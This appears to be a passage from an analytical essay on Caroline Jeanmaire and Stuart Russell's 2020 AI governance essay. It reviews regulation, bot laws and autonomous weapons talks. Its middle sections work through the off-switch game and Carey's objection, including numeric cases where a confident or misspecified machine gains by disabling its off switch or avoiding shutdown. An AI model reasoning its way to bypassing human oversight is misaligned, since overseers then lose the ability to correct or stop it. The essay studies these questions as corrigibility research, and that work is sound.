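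He was right about the US. The EU's lead in 2020 was mostly in intention, since its assessment list was not binding, but it then passed the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026). The White House's accord with AI companies, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, "What's In A Name?", November 2026).

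The comparison with China is less clear. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, more than two years before the AI Act entered into force. But China was still working on broader legislation in November 2026, when its economic planning agency promised to speed it up (ifeng, "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'", November 2026).

EU rules could become a global standard if other governments copied them, or if companies found it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to build a separate product for Europe. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in placing extra duties on higher-risk uses, but this is well short of a world standard, particularly as the US has taken a different approach. Companies have a strong reason to comply in Europe because they could otherwise lose that market, but they can also release a model there later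 or without some of its features. Russell's forecast that the EU would lead has proved more accurate than his suggestion that the rest of the world might follow.

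## What Jeanmaire wrote and said in public

Jeanmaire's main publication from her time at CHAI is a short essay with Russell, *From the Standard Model of AI to Provably Beneficial Systems*. It appeared in April 2020 in *AI Governance in 2019*, a review edited at the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science. Russell and Jeanmaire make four claims in it:

- The AI principles that the OECD and a group of Beijing institutions published in 2019 are a good foundation.
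- California's law on disclosing bots is a first step towards a right to know when one is dealing with a machine.
- The governance of lethal autonomous weapons lags dangerously.
- People can keep control of machines more capable than themselves only if AI researchers replace the standard model.

### The Shanghai review

The review has 44 short articles by 50 experts, according to Lanteigne's *Research summary* (2020) for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. CAIDG's *AI Governance in 2019* (2020), a notice from a research center in Singapore, instead gives more than 50 experts from 44 institutions. Four OpenAI employees wrote about the release of GPT-2, and Fu Ying, the former vice-minister whom Russell had met, wrote about the need for a partnership between China and the United States. Lanteigne liked the mix of countries and the number of women, 20 out of 50, but called it unacceptable that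 none of the experts was Black.

Officials at the institute named the OECD principles, laws on facial recognition and greater corporate involvement as important developments, according to SHINE's local news report *Shanghai institute releases major report on AI*. Russell and Jeanmaire also chose the OECD principles, but not the other two.

Jeanmaire is also credited with helping to edit the review. This makes it somewhat more likely that she, rather than Russell, dealt with the Shanghai editors, but her help could have ranged from correcting English to finding contributors.

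### Principles, bots and weapons

The OECD's AI principles have held up fairly well as a foundation. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted them in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. By February 2026 the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, was promoting coordinated transparency and incident reporting at a meeting in New Delhi, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Those steps are more practical than a list of principles, but the speakers had met to discuss how far safety measures were falling behind the technology.

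Since the Beijing principles were published, China has made binding rules for several kinds of AI, but those rules came from government regulators, and it's unclear how much the principles influenced them.

California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001, took effect in July 2019. It bans using a bot to deceive Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot. The law doesn't cover bots that befriend people or spread rumors without trying to sell anything or influence an election.

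"First step" has proved a fair description. In 2025 California passed Senate Bill 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human, even when nobody is selling anything. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. These laws impose duties on companies in particular places and do not yet amount to a general right.

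Russell and Jeanmaire were right to worry about the pace of talks on autonomous weapons. Governments had been meeting in Geneva for years and by the end of 2019 had agreed only on non-binding guiding principles. The conference works by consensus, so a few unwilling states can hold up everyone else. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, it agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have yet to decide whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

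The gap that Russell and Jeanmaire described in 2020 is still there. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). If both schedules hold, the command will be running about a year before the experts' text is due.

### The off-switch game

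The mathematical core of the claim about control is a small model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell. In the model, a machine is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by telling a person its plan and waiting for them to allow the action or press the off switch. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person. The person knows whether the action is good or bad for them, but the machine is uncertain.

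Suppose the machine estimates a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, compared with 0 for switching off. But a person who always judges correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Leaving the switch alone is worth 4 more than acting at once because it avoids the expected loss from a bad action.

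Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information, since a free and accurate answer can't make a decision worse on average.

Real people sometimes block a good action or allow a bad one. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e* points. Acting is worth 2 points, so the machine does better by bypassing the person when *e* is above 0.4. The threshold is 0.4 because the machine has a 0.4 chance of being wrong if it acts, and with equal stakes on both sides it should defer only to someone with a lower chance of being wrong.

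The machine therefore tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring, person never errs | Value of deferring, person errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which deferring loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

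In the last row the machine is certain, so it gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge. If the person might make a mistake, the machine does better by disabling the switch. These calculations don't depend on whether the machine is right. Suppose the machine is certain that an action is worth +10, but it is really worth −10. The machine computes 10 for acting and 9 for deferring to someone who errs a tenth of the time, so it acts, and the person loses 10. If the person pressed the switch, the machine would treat the press as a mistake and keep its estimate, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

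The fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and give the machine a bell-shaped range of estimates with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π′ is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as it gets better for them, and Pr(C) is the probability that they overrule the machine's best guess. Uncertainty helps only if the person's choices track what is good for them. If the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike, π′ would be zero and leaving the switch connected would be a pure cost.

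Sometimes a machine should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. This is sensible, but it leaves the machine to judge who is too error-prone to be obeyed. A very capable machine might reasonably conclude that most adults make many mistakes by its standards, and by the same argument it would have a reason to overrule them.

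Designers also can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a later study of the same game, summarises the paper as finding that a machine that is too unsure keeps asking and is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, get the information it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself.

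### Carey's objection

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the machine's account of what people value. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to the person in half of cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, and the machine therefore counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A machine with this error takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it. The error and the bad case occur together 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever they do.

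Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine rates the risky action above shutdown under every possibility it considers. It is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but it doesn't consider that its own reward function might be wrong.

Carey then tries some repairs. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action first and shut the machine down if it disobeys. That earns 1 point when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will avoid the situations where the switch works if it can. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes even a working machine shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the machine would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves the machine worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny gain.

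The 10% is invented, so the example can't show how often this would happen, but sign errors do happen. In 2019 OpenAI researchers reported that a bug had reversed the reward while they were training a version of GPT-2, and the training had pushed the model towards the outputs people liked least. Even one such case matters for an off switch, because people need it most when something else has already gone wrong. Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify, and that would work even if the rest of the system was badly wrong. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within CHAI's framework, so his objection is more to relying on uncertainty alone than to assistance games.

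Russell conceded the main point in CHAI's 2020 report, writing that the off-switch result "does not fully resolve" the problem because a machine that starts from the wrong assumptions can still resist shutdown. He thought the paper had nonetheless "taken a bite out of" the problem and made it easier to say which assumptions fail. That seems fair, but "provably" in the essay's title is justified only if those assumptions hold, and a proof within the model can't show that a real machine meets them.

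### Other assumptions

Later researchers found that the result can fail even with a rational person and no programming errors. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and only the machine knows which version its code was written for. A mismatch can crash the computer. If the machine always asks permission, the person has to answer without knowing which version the code is for, and the two can do better if the machine sometimes doesn't ask. This matters for very capable machines, since they will often know things that their overseers don't. *Human Control* (2023) gives several conditions for an assistance-game machine to shut down properly, including a related one that the machine must know what the human has observed.

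*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises another objection, that the result applies only to a machine already trying to serve human preferences, and building one is a difficult open problem. This is probably the most important gap in practice. The off-switch game shows that a machine with the right goal and suitable uncertainty would defer, but not how to give a machine that goal.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is a right goal to find. Assistance games represent a person's values as a utility function, a single scale on which every outcome has a score. If some values can't be compared, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, no such scale exists, and a machine that is only uncertain about which scale is correct can't represent that possibility. The objection is weaker for the off switch than for assistance in general, since a person only has to judge whether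 one action is better than doing nothing, though even that judgment may have no correct answer if the action trades liberty against equality.

### Assistance games since 2025

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-wrote, describes an assistant that helps a player build a house in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible houses the player wants. The best version of a standard learning method built about 7% of the house. The AssistanceZero method, which predicts the person's actions and the rewards separately and then plans ahead, built 27%. A simulated player working with it needed 158 actions instead of 200 and finished more of the house.

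It also helped real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. In one case the assistant had built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, it removed the other extra blocks. CHAI had hoped for this behavior, in which an assistant treats a correction as evidence about what the person wants. But nobody tested whether the assistant would accept being switched off, and mistakes in Minecraft do little harm.

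Three papers from 2026 extend this work. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of games that a machine can solve exactly because the person's first move reveals the goal, though the general problem remains intractable. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods for a person and a machine that interact repeatedly and must learn how to communicate. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* adapts the framework to language-model agents that must decide whether to ask what a user meant. This last use may be the easiest for companies to adopt, because good questions make a product better as well as safer.

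The standard model is far from being replaced. Laidlaw and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as part of the dominant way to train AI assistants, and assistance games as poorly studied. In RLHF, developers train a reward function on people's ratings and then train the assistant to score well on it. This is somewhat closer to CHAI's position because the objective comes from people's judgments, but the assistant has no built-in reason to stay uncertain about what its user wants.

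*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) already listed two ways besides uncertainty to make a machine accept shutdown: making it indifferent to being switched off, and making it act as if that will never happen. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) set out a small group of separate objectives that guarantee the machine accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game. Russell and Jeanmaire's claim that a machine with a fixed objective can have a reason to resist control is well supported, but their stronger claim, that control requires replacing the whole standard model, is much less certain.

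### Whose views were they?

A joint essay can't show which author supplied which view. The argument about control is certainly Russell's, since he had helped to develop it before Jeanmaire joined CHAI and later made it again under his own name in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022). There he calls the standard model a mistake and cites the off-switch result as support. Jeanmaire was presumably willing to defend the argument too, since she signed the essay.

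The rest of the joint essay is not clearly Jeanmaire's work. The OECD, state laws and arms talks are closer to her training than to Russell's, but he had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, and he also discusses policy in the 2022 essay. There he argues that researchers must first agree on how to design beneficial AI so that policymakers have something concrete to regulate, and he is pessimistic about enforcement because governments haven't managed to stop malware. The joint essay gives more credit to principles and early laws. Jeanmaire may have brought that emphasis, but an essay for a review of AI governance would probably have it anyway.

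### Talks and work on international coordination

Jeanmaire also spoke at the 2020 EA Student Summit, in a session on AI careers with Evan Hubinger, a technical AI safety researcher. The pairing suggests the organisers wanted students to hear about both policy and technical work. They didn't publish a transcript, so there is no good basis for attributing specific career advice to her.

All her biographies give international coordination as her research subject, but there is no known paper by her on it from her time at CHAI. The articles on US and Chinese industry that the Foresight Institute mentions seem to date from her earlier job at The Future Society. She may have written internal papers or advised people privately, as staff at research centers often do.

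The University of Oxford's *Research models of international coordination to ensure the safety and reliability* announces a talk Jeanmaire gave on 2 February 2023 to a student-run discussion group in socio-legal studies. The title almost repeats the description of her research in the 2020 biographies, so she was still working on much the same question more than a year after leaving CHAI.
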